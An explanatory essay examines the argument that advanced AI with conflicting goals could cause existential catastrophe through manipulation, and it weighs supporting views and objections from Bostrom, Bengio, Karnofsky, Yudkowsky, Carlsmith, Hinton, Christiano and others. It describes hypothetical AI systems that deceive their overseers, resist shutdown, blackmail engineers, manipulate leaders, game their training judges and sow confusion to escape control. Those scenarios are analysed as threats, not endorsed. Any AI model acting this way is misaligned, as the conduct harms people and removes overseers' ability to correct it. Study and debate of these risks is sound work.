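# Conflicting goals and manipulation as an existential threat from advanced AI: the argument, its premises and the objections

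## The argument in six premises

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. Writers on the subject describe several routes to that outcome, including engineered pandemics and cyberattacks. In one route that needs no weapons, an AI system more capable than people has goals that conflict with theirs, and it changes what they believe and do, without their noticing, until humans no longer control what happens next. The system could manipulate even the people responsible for keeping it in check, since it can usually talk to anyone who can switch it off.

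Spelled out, the argument has six premises:

1. Capability: people will build AI systems that plan towards goals and surpass humans in the skills that bring influence.
2. Conflict: the goals of some of these systems will conflict with ours, so that what best serves the system's goal is bad for the people affected.
3. Power-seeking: the conflict gives those systems reason to gain control and to resist correction.
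4. Influence: they can change what people believe and do by enough to matter.
5. Concealment: they can do so without the targets, or anyone able to stop them, recognising it.
6. Scale: this influence can become a permanent loss of human control.

The conclusion is that AI systems could bring about an existential catastrophe by manipulating people. Premises 1 and 2 are predictions, but premises 4 to 6 concern only what such systems are able to do, so the argument does not show that a catastrophe will happen.

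The conclusion depends on all six premises. Without capability, no system could do what the other premises describe. Without conflict, capable systems may be very influential, but we would have little reason to mind. A system whose goal conflicts with ours but which accepts correction does damage only until somebody notices and retrains it. If premise 4 fails, a power-seeking system cannot talk anyone into giving up control and would need force or hacking, which belong to a different argument. If premise 6 fails, society suffers for about a decade, perhaps from a stolen election or a captured ministry, and then recovers.

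Premise 5 explains why nobody steps in, but other explanations are possible. People might see exactly what a system is doing and let it continue because they like what it tells them or because they profit. That would also end in catastrophe, but the argument would then rest on human weakness or greed and would need different evidence.

Because all six must hold together, their probabilities multiply, each one conditional on those before it:

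P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

If every factor is given 90%, the product is about 53%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 50% each it is under 2%. These numbers are only illustrations. The premises are not independent, although the numbers can make them seem so. A system skilled enough to satisfy premise 1 is also more likely to satisfy premises 4 and 5.

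A weaker conclusion, that AI manipulation will do serious but recoverable harm, requires much less. It does not need premise 6, by definition, or premise 3. A companion chatbot whose training rewards time spent in conversation can keep a lonely user away from friends for a year without seeking control of anything or resisting retraining. Premise 5 is also unnecessary, since plenty of harm happens in plain view. The conclusion still requires conflict, a modest version of capability, and enough influence to sway some people. If a human fraudster supplies the hostile aim, even premise 2 is unnecessary, and the case is one of misuse.

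### Goals without minds

In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably steers towards across varied circumstances. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense because its moves work towards checkmate whatever the opponent plays. This definition leaves open whether the program is conscious or enjoys winning.

The definition avoids a dispute among researchers over whether words like "belief" and "intention" apply at all to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on machine persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest looking instead at the mechanism that produces the goal-like behaviour, and they name three possibilities. The training text may contain examples of people behaving that way,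 developers may have rewarded the behaviour in later training, or a user may have asked for it, for instance by telling the model to get somebody to donate to charity. The mechanism matters for premise 3. A goal that comes from one user's request may vanish when the conversation ends, which gives a system little reason to secure its own future, whereas a goal built in by training could persist across conversations.

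Goal conflict is also broader than misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The companion chatbot above has a goal that conflicts with the user's interests, even though it may be doing exactly what its developer intended.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion here means any communication meant to change what a person believes or does, by fair or unfair means. The finer distinctions below largely follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments from Google DeepMind. In an invented case that illustrates them, an AI system processes planning applications for a city, and an official has to decide whether to renew its contract.

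In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about its aim and offers facts and reasons that the target can examine. For example, the system shows the official its processing times next to those of the old office, and she is convinced after checking the records.

Manipulation bypasses or weakens the target's reasoning, often with its aim concealed. Suppose the system has noticed that its target dreads blame. Late on a Friday, it sends her a list of every city where a change of supplier went wrong and leaves out the many where it went well.

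Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. For example, the system falsely tells her that the only rival supplier has withdrawn.

Coercion restricts a person's choices by force or threat. For example, the system threatens to publish her private messages unless she signs. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because the threat doesn't change her mind about anything. It also fits premise 5 badly, because the victim knows about the threat and it stays concealed only if she keeps quiet.

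Fair and unfair persuasion are hard to tell apart in practice. Every item on that Friday list was true, and Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between the two. The word "deliberately" is also a problem, because a machine may have no intentions. They therefore propose a behavioural test, which counts a system as strategically deceptive if it can produce true statements when instructions or rewards favour them, but produces misleading ones when those bring a higher reward. A chatbot that gets a date wrong at random is not strategically deceptive by this test, however many people it misleads.

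A persuader can hide its influence, its aim or the fact that it is a machine, and it can hide one of these without hiding the others. Software that orders search results can hide its influence, shifting the choice of a reader who thinks she is only looking something up. In the Google DeepMind experiments, participants discussed a topic with a model over at least five exchanges, unaware that the researchers had given the model a covert goal. In one version the researchers also told the model not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone, so a hidden aim does not require false statements. An account that poses as a retired nurse and campaigns openly against a hospital's closure conceals only that a machine wrote the posts.

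Premise 5 can hold even if a system hides only its influence or only the aim of that influence, because hiding either may be enough to stop a target from resisting. A label reading "you are talking to an AI" reveals neither. But the premise also covers people able to intervene, such as a developer who reads thousands of the system's conversations and may see a pattern that no single user could.

### Where the argument came from

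The general worry dates back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". He added that it would be the last invention we would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

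Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, made persuasion a major part of the argument. A common objection was that engineers could confine a dangerous AI to an isolated computer and let it communicate only by text. In 2002 Yudkowsky responded with a role-playing game in which he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, communicating only by text. He reported that the first two volunteers let him out. He never published the transcripts, so the games illustrate premise 4 better than they support it.

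The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the argument much of its present structure in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Premise 2 relies on what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Premise 3 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bostrom also anticipated premise 5, writing that a superintelligent system might hide its real intentions until people could no longer stop it.

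On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics replied that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The statement also does not specify how AI would cause extinction. Someone who feared viruses engineered with AI could sign it while thinking premises 4 and 5 far-fetched, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for this argument.

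Catalogues of AI risk are more specific. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, including "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". In their description, such a system might seek power through means that include manipulation and deception. Human use of AI for fraud or propaganda falls under separate categories. An entry in the catalogue shows that experts have described a risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is likely. The researchers did not record likelihood or severity.

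By November 2026, people concerned about AI takeover (the permanent displacement of humans from control, by force or otherwise) had become more pessimistic. They now feared dangers within the next few years that they had once placed perhaps a decade away, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), although most of this small community still expected the extreme dangers to be years away, not months. Much of that shift comes from new evidence on premise 1.

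### The evidence for premise 1

Planning towards a goal involves completing long tasks without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this ability with a figure it calls the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that would take a person an hour, however long the model itself runs.

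METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that rate lasts, the length will grow tenfold each year. OpenAI launched a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

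The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks barely get harder for an AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Because this range is far below a working week, the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the latest measurements.

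AI systems do worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) succeeded at its own research tasks. Between March and October 2026 the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It varied widely with the type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some of the code that serves models to users. The agents thus had about even odds on tasks of roughly three hours, which is far short of a week. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the discrepancy is a reason to distrust the well-known trend lines, because tests favour tidy problems that a computer can mark. He has a point that tests can overstate both how capable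 the systems are and how fast they are improving. But both sets of figures are rising, and the agents' success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the gain to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own pace on a similar measure. The two results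 leave it unclear how soon premise 1 might become fully true.

This evidence concerns long tasks, but premise 1 also requires superiority in the skills that bring influence, where the results in the same METR update are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and its staff judged none of the designs useful. It also reports that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then reward success automatically, millions of times.

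Influence seems to fall on both sides of that divide. Developers can quickly and easily measure whether a reader clicked, or agreed by the end of a chat, and Jones and Bergen point out that they could use such signals to train models to persuade. Steering a government over several years offers no such signal. Nobody can repeat it a million times and grade the results, so it looks much more like the work on which models still trail people.

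## The view that an AI with conflicting goals would manipulate its way to control

An AI system that tried to steer a government, or anything larger, would start from a weak position, because it runs on computers that people own, power, repair and can switch off. Writers who accept the argument think it would overcome this weakness through manipulation. Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Superintelligence*, where social manipulation is one of six skills he called superpowers, along with hacking, strategy and technological research. An AI that excelled at it could recruit human supporters, persuade its keepers to release it, or talk governments into policies that suited it. The people it persuaded could then do what it could not do itself.

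### Why an AI would need people

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning in detail in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They start with a system that can make long plans and has a goal its developers did not intend. Whatever the goal is, such a system can work out that it will not reach it if somebody shuts it down or replaces it, so it plans to stay in operation. To be sure of staying in operation, it would have to stop depending on the people who could shut it down. It cannot do that at once, because until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, it relies on human industry for its electricity and chips, and on people for most other physical work.

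Most people who knew the system's goal would refuse to help it, and its developers would have good reason to shut it down. A system that is still weaker than humanity therefore has reason to influence people while hiding its goal. Proponents note that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can act on the world through its operators, and they cite Yudkowsky's role-played persuasion games of 2002. The system would not need to be malicious to act this way. It would behave well for as long as that served its goal and stop once it could win. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn.

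Humans might try to bargain with such a system. Bengio and colleagues think a bargain would hold only while each side could seriously hurt the other, as with two countries that both have nuclear weapons. It would end when the AI became strong enough to do without us.

The least secure part of this argument is the claim that people would refuse to help. Bengio and colleagues say that some people would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and these people might help knowingly. Many others would help without asking questions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) lists payment first among the ways a system could obtain human labour, ahead of promises, persuasion and threats. A data-centre technician, for example, would replace failed disks for a salary without being persuaded. An AI system could get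 much of what it needed through ordinary business, and it would have to hide its aim mainly from people with the power to stop it. Carlsmith adds that larger plans are harder to hide, because laboratories and factories are difficult to overlook.

### The dictator, the child and the Go player

Bengio and colleagues argue that to sway a government with a rigid hierarchy, an AI only has to influence the leaders, who then direct everyone below them. In their example, an AI persuades a dictator to take actions that further its goal in exchange for technological or political advantages. The dictator might know he is dealing with a machine, and might even receive everything it promised. For example, he could build it data centres in return for better surveillance of his opponents, without knowing what the AI would later use the data centres for. The AI would then have hidden only its aim, which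 is enough for premise 5. Bengio and colleagues consider autocracies more exposed than democracies because an autocracy has fewer checks on a leader's mistakes.

In a democracy the AI would have to reach far more people, mostly through social media. In their view, today's deepfakes (faked recordings of real people) give only a slight idea of what that might involve. Humans design deepfakes, and a recording cannot keep up a conversation with a sceptical viewer as an AI system can.

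Every attempt at manipulation is risky for the AI, since a person who resists may expose part of the plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the AI could lower this risk by earning someone's trust long before asking for anything, or by nudging a person who is already undecided between two actions. A system that expected its developers to replace it soon might accept a high risk of exposure. If so, we should expect some clumsy attempts to be discovered before any attempt succeeds, at least if several systems of varying skill are trying.

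No one has observed a superhuman persuader, so this part of the case rests on analogies. One analogy is an intelligent adult who talks a child into something that is bad for the child. The adult knows more, reasons better and understands psychology better, and an unscrupulous adult will also ignore ethical limits. The comparison makes it easier to see how a more capable persuader can prevail over someone who is free to refuse. But adults also have authority over children, who depend on them for food and shelter, while an AI system talking to a government minister has no such authority, at least at first. Even with that authority, adults often fail to persuade children.

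The other analogy is with the board game Go, where AI systems beat the best human players with strategies those players had not foreseen. People have some defences against manipulation by other people, but an AI might find methods against which those defences are useless. This is possible, but Go is unusually well suited to discovering new strategies because the rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a program can play millions of games against itself. An AI could practise in a similar way on short conversations, but not on elections or other long political contests.

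### How training could reward manipulation

A system might learn to manipulate people even if nobody wanted it to. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains how in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Developers train AI systems partly by trial and error. A judge rates the system's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If the judge believes something false, an honest answer gets a bad rating and a false answer that agrees with the judge gets a good one.

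Over many questions, the system could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what the judge will believe and say that. The two habits earn the same ratings when the judge is right, but the second earns higher ratings when the judge is wrong, so in the long run training favours it. Having a panel check some of the answers does not solve the problem, because the ratings then reward whatever convinces the panel. Karnofsky gives an early example from robotics. Researchers were training a robot to grasp objects, and it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping.

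The same looseness affects the system's goals. Karnofsky compares training with natural selection, which favoured our ancestors only for having descendants but produced people who want status and pleasure, and who invented contraception. Rewarding an AI for useful work may likewise produce a system that aims at something merely correlated with useful work. Whatever its goal, the system could probably achieve that goal more fully if it controlled the world and nobody could turn it off.

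He also doubts that we would get a clear warning. When developers catch a system deceiving people, they train it to stop, but they can only penalise the deception they notice. The system may become honest, or it may become more careful not to get caught, and its behaviour would look the same either way. Accidents would become rarer and most people would relax. This makes his view hard to test, because he expects the safety record to improve steadily in both cases. Researchers can try to tell the cases apart by examining the system's internal workings. Bengio and colleagues think this could be useful, but that it may find deception without ever being able to certify that there is none.

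Karnofsky concludes that disaster is likely by default if companies race ahead with methods like today's and take no specific measures against the problems he describes. Companies do take some measures, so the real world is less reckless than the one he assumes, and the risk depends on how much those measures help. He calls the last step of his argument, that unintended aims would threaten humanity's existence, "reasonably convincing", but less so than the rest of the piece.

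### Sable and its human helpers

The most uncompromising version of the case is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, and Soares is its president. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the book at length.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mostly for premise 2, again using natural selection as their main comparison. They imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to express delight at the conversation. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills everybody. In another, strings of nonsense score higher on its measure of engagement than any conversation does, much as opioids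 affect the brain more strongly than ordinary pleasures. While Mink is still weak, though, it tells its makers that it wants good chats with humans, because saying so keeps them happy.

Manipulation plays a larger part in their story of a takeover, which Alexander summarises. An AI called Sable escapes its developer's control, and copies of it start collecting money, computing power and human helpers. Some helpers believe Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. Sable regains influence inside the company by hacking and by deceiving staff. Later it releases an engineered disease that gives people cancer, and humanity, influenced by Sable's chatbots, gives it vast computing resources to search for cures. Sable needs people to keep the data centres running until it has enough robots or better technology, at which point it kills them or lets them die.

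The manipulation in this story is easier than it sounds. People facing an epidemic of cancer would probably give an AI the computers to look for a cure without any clever persuasion, so the AI would mainly need to hide that it had caused the epidemic.

Alexander shares the general worry but thinks the story reads like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. It depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes one AI much more capable than the rest, an assumption he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares needed to justify. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned during testing, the company releases it anyway for the usual commercial reasons, and people hand it control of the economy bit by bit because that makes economic sense. If he is right, the AI needs to hide its goal and be useful but hardly needs to persuade anyone, so premise 5 matters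 as much as ever and premise 4 matters much less.

### Hinton and Christiano on manipulation

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics, has done much to bring the idea of AI manipulation to the public. After leaving Google in 2023, he told CNN that AI would learn "ways of manipulating people", according to The News International's *AI would learn to manipulate humans, warns Godfather of AI*. That October he predicted that rogue systems would use this skill to stop people from switching them off, as Hogg reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (2023). In a clip that Storyboard18 covered in September 2025, he described emotional manipulation as a greater danger than killer robots and said that anyone who debated such a system would lose.

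Hinton gives much the same reason as Bengio and colleagues. He argues that a system that can reason will see that it cannot achieve its goals if it ceases to exist, so it will adopt the sub-goal of staying in existence. It will then "do things like blackmail people", he said in an interview quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. A system that blackmails an engineer has shown some drive to preserve itself, which supports premise 3. But because blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, it does not show that the system can change minds unnoticed.

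Paul Christiano described a different kind of influence in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano formerly led research at OpenAI on keeping AI systems in line with human interests, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then took drastic action to shut AI down, he said, the system could spread confusion, so that ordinary people would not know whether to blame the AI, a government abusing it or the technology companies.

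This version requires far less persuasion than the example of the dictator. The AI only has to keep people from agreeing on what to do, without convincing anyone of a particular belief. It also requires less concealment, since it could work even if people knew that something was badly wrong and suspected an AI. Carlsmith had described the same tactic in his 2021 report, where a system might weaken human institutions by sowing confusion, conflict and mistrust. The weakness of this version is that confusion may delay a government without transferring its power to anyone. For humans to lose control permanently, the AI would have to use the delay for something else.

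### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith also estimated the probability of the danger. He broke it down into six claims about the world by 2070, which differ from premises 1 to 6 above, and gave each claim a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Claim, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
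| People can feasibly and affordably build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
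| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six claims. In a note added in May 2022, he said his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate claims.

Carlsmith gave two of the claims only 40%. One was about the difficulty of building safe systems, and he was unsure how many dangerous systems would look good enough to deploy. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment unless the systems actively deceived their testers, and he did not know how common such deception would be. Anyone who finds Karnofsky's account of training convincing would choose a higher number. Changing this factor from 40% to 80% doubles his overall estimate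 to about 10%.

The other 40% is the probability that very large damage grows into a complete loss of human power. Humanity could recover from a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. But if AI systems had already done that much damage, earlier corrections would have failed.

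That last point shows how multiplication can make the result too low. People estimating a later claim may not fully imagine that all the earlier ones have come true, and so they treat the claims as more independent than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities out of caution, which matters more as the list gets longer, since twelve claims at 90% each give only 28%. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the claims were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason Carlsmith described his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

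Multiplication can also make the result too high. A short list of premises may combine several uncertain steps into one. For a loss of power to become complete, AI systems would have to overcome resistance in many countries and then keep control for good, and somebody who estimated each part separately might end up well below 40%. The estimates may also err in the same direction. Carlsmith warned that the people he discussed these questions with were "heavily selected" for being worried about them. If that raised each of his six figures by a tenth, the product would be 77% too high.

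He checked his result by condensing the argument into three claims, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. In his more informative sensitivity tests, the total fell to about 1% with low figures for every claim and rose to about 40% with high ones. His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

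### How likely its holders think it is

Some people who hold this view have since given much higher probabilities over much shorter periods. In September 2026 Christiano put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In his November lectures he said that the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if laboratories built AI as fast as they could and nobody intervened. Hinton told reporters that the lectures had terrified him and that he would pass the warning on to a group of government leaders.

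In December 2024, Hinton himself put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. If the risk is the same every year, that is between 0.4% and 0.7% a year, compared with about 5% a year for Christiano's 15%. Extinction is a narrower event than loss of control, which explains part of the difference. The two estimates were also made almost two years apart, during a period of rapid progress in AI.

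Nobody has a good method for producing such numbers. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises a conversation in which Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within twenty years and called such estimates "just gut feelings". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, objected that Hinton's extinction estimate was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting a particular event, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika reported the exchange in October 2026. Huang is right that no measurements support Hinton's figure, but none support a reassuringly low figure either.

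Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that disaster will follow if AI development continues. They avoid giving a number, but Alexander guesses that people at MIRI would say 95% to 99%. His own figure is below 25%, and he puts most people in AI safety between 5% and 30%. This difference affects the policies they support. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international treaty that bans further AI progress and allows military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Alexander would rather make AI companies more honest and transparent, and study how AI systems acquire their goals.

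A person can find the risk unacceptable without being nearly certain of catastrophe, or even estimating its probability. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood unknown and appeal to the precautionary principle, under which extreme possible harm warrants caution even when its probability is uncertain. However, the bus passenger in Hinton's comparison can walk home, while giving up advanced AI might mean giving up new medicines. Bengio and colleagues respond to this concern by proposing a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, so that people could keep many of the benefits.

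The estimates are also less independent than they look. Carlsmith thanks Christiano, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares, among others, for comments on his work. They disagree sharply about the odds, which suggests that they do not simply copy one another, but when several of them find the same step plausible, they may have convinced each other of it.

### One route among several

People who hold this view disagree about how much of the danger comes from manipulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, found that those who expect humanity to lose control imagine a wide range of ways it could happen. At one end, a single system that had seemed cooperative suddenly takes over, which requires a long period of deception beforehand. At the other, people gradually cede control as AI replaces them in the economy, politics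 and society, which might require very little deception.

In most of the detailed accounts, manipulation is one tool among many. Carlsmith discusses eleven factors that could help or hinder a system seeking power, and only secrecy, human labour and social influence directly concern manipulation. The others include hacking, money and automated infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues describe a plan in which the AI first gathers resources and skills, then gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity, for example with engineered diseases. Karnofsky thinks AI systems no more capable than a highly capable human could defeat humanity by sheer numbers once companies had deployed them throughout the economy.

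Hinton expects other dangers to arrive sooner. He told The Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl" could happen in 2026 or 2027, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He meant an AI attack on infrastructure that causes a worldwide power cut or a week-long collapse of the payment system. He added that he does not consider himself a doomer, since he does not think AI will necessarily wipe out humanity.

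Others are reluctant to describe any route. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. Bengio and colleagues defend this reluctance by comparing it to chess, where nobody can predict the best programs' moves but everybody knows the programs will beat us. The comparison is fair if we grant that the AI is better than us overall. Thousands of games have shown this for chess programs, but it is still an open question for persuasion and politics. Anyone who holds the view without saying how an AI would win therefore has to show in some other way that it could.

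The published probabilities don't measure the risk from manipulation specifically, because none of them separates it from the other routes to control. Christiano's 15% covers loss of control by any means, as did Carlsmith's 5%. Someone could accept either figure and still think most of the danger comes from hacking or engineered diseases.

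## The view that persuasive AI is dangerous without goals of its own

Some writers accept that AI could change minds on a large scale without people noticing, but think premises 2 and 3 are unnecessary. People already have conflicting goals and seek power. If AI gives them a much better means of persuasion, the result could be disastrous even if no AI system has goals of its own.

### Persuasion tools and collective reasoning

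Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an early version of this case in 2020. He described several kinds of persuasion tool, most of which already existed in weak form. Some software tests which messages work on which people, and some chooses what people see in their news feeds. A chatbot can talk to the target directly, while a "coach" follows a conversation and advises a human persuader on what to say next. Such a tool may steer a conversation towards agreement, but it needs no plans beyond that, and somebody else chooses what it argues for.

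Kokotajlo compared ideologies to species competing for territory. A movement with good persuasion tools can keep its members loyal and win over outsiders. If every movement had equally good tools, the balance between them might not change. But a large movement has more money to spend on tools and more data to train them with, and the tools improve with use, so each success makes the next one easier. He expected this feedback loop to leave the world with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

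The tools could also learn faster than the people they target. People defend themselves against propaganda partly by learning to recognise it, and they used to have time to do so because propagandists could find out what was working only slowly and unreliably. A system that learns from millions of conversations could change its approach before most people recognised the old one.

The harm would be that society reasons less well about everything, including the dangers of AI. Kokotajlo expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too. He gave only a 5% chance that this problem matters more than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he thought small effects could still be important. For example, a 10% advantage in how fast a movement's ideas spread adds up over many rounds of sharing.

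His evidence in 2020 was mostly an impression that public reasoning had deteriorated over the previous decade, despite search engines and Wikipedia. This is weak evidence because much else changed in those years. For better evidence, he later suggested measuring the cost of censorship and the effectiveness of propaganda over time, and comparing propaganda with other influences such as face-to-face conversation. He would worry if one censor with AI assistants did the work of hundreds and an hour of propaganda was twice as effective as in 2020. If researchers found no such trend, his case would be much weaker.

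One reader objected that misuse of writing and radio had declined as more people began to write and broadcast, because the truth is persuasive in the long run. Kokotajlo replied that this might be true of science and business, but not of religion or politics.

### The opinionated companion

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, studied the same danger in 2021 and doubted that short conversations would do much. She argued that evolution should have left people with some resistance to strangers who try to talk them into important decisions. Experiments by Oxford researchers and the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, however, suggest that short conversations can be quite effective. Barnes was more concerned about long relationships, because friends and partners probably shape people's opinions far more than advertisements do. A company that runs AI companions could supply every voter with a charming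 friend, which no campaign can do.

Barnes described what she would count as moderately competent persuasion. After some months with a personalised companion, a user would have about an even chance of forming an emotional bond with it. The companion would then affect the user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, and whoever controlled it could choose those opinions. This is a demanding standard, but it does not require the companion to win arguments with a hostile stranger.

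She guessed that persuasion, apart from misalignment, was about a tenth as serious as the standard danger of misaligned AI. She thought it would matter most if persuasive AI arrived at least a year before AI that could plan strategically over months. After that, people should worry mainly about the planning systems seeking power for themselves. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown rapidly, which suggests that the interval between the two may be short, or that part of it has already passed.

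### How human influence could fade

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. It says that economies and governments serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income pays for labour.

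If AI did most of the work, the economy would depend less on people. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as some oil-rich states already show. If it also automated its police and army, it would not have to fear officers refusing orders.

Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture is closest to the argument about manipulation. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, and a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a belief could be and still spread. If AI systems come to write, select and pass on most of what people read, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to generate and test new ideas faster than societies can learn to resist the bad ones.

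Their explanation of why nobody would stop this does not rely on premise 5. Everyone might see what was happening, but a company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profited from the change could spend some of the money to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies would also create new dependence. If a state paid everyone an income from AI profits, its citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

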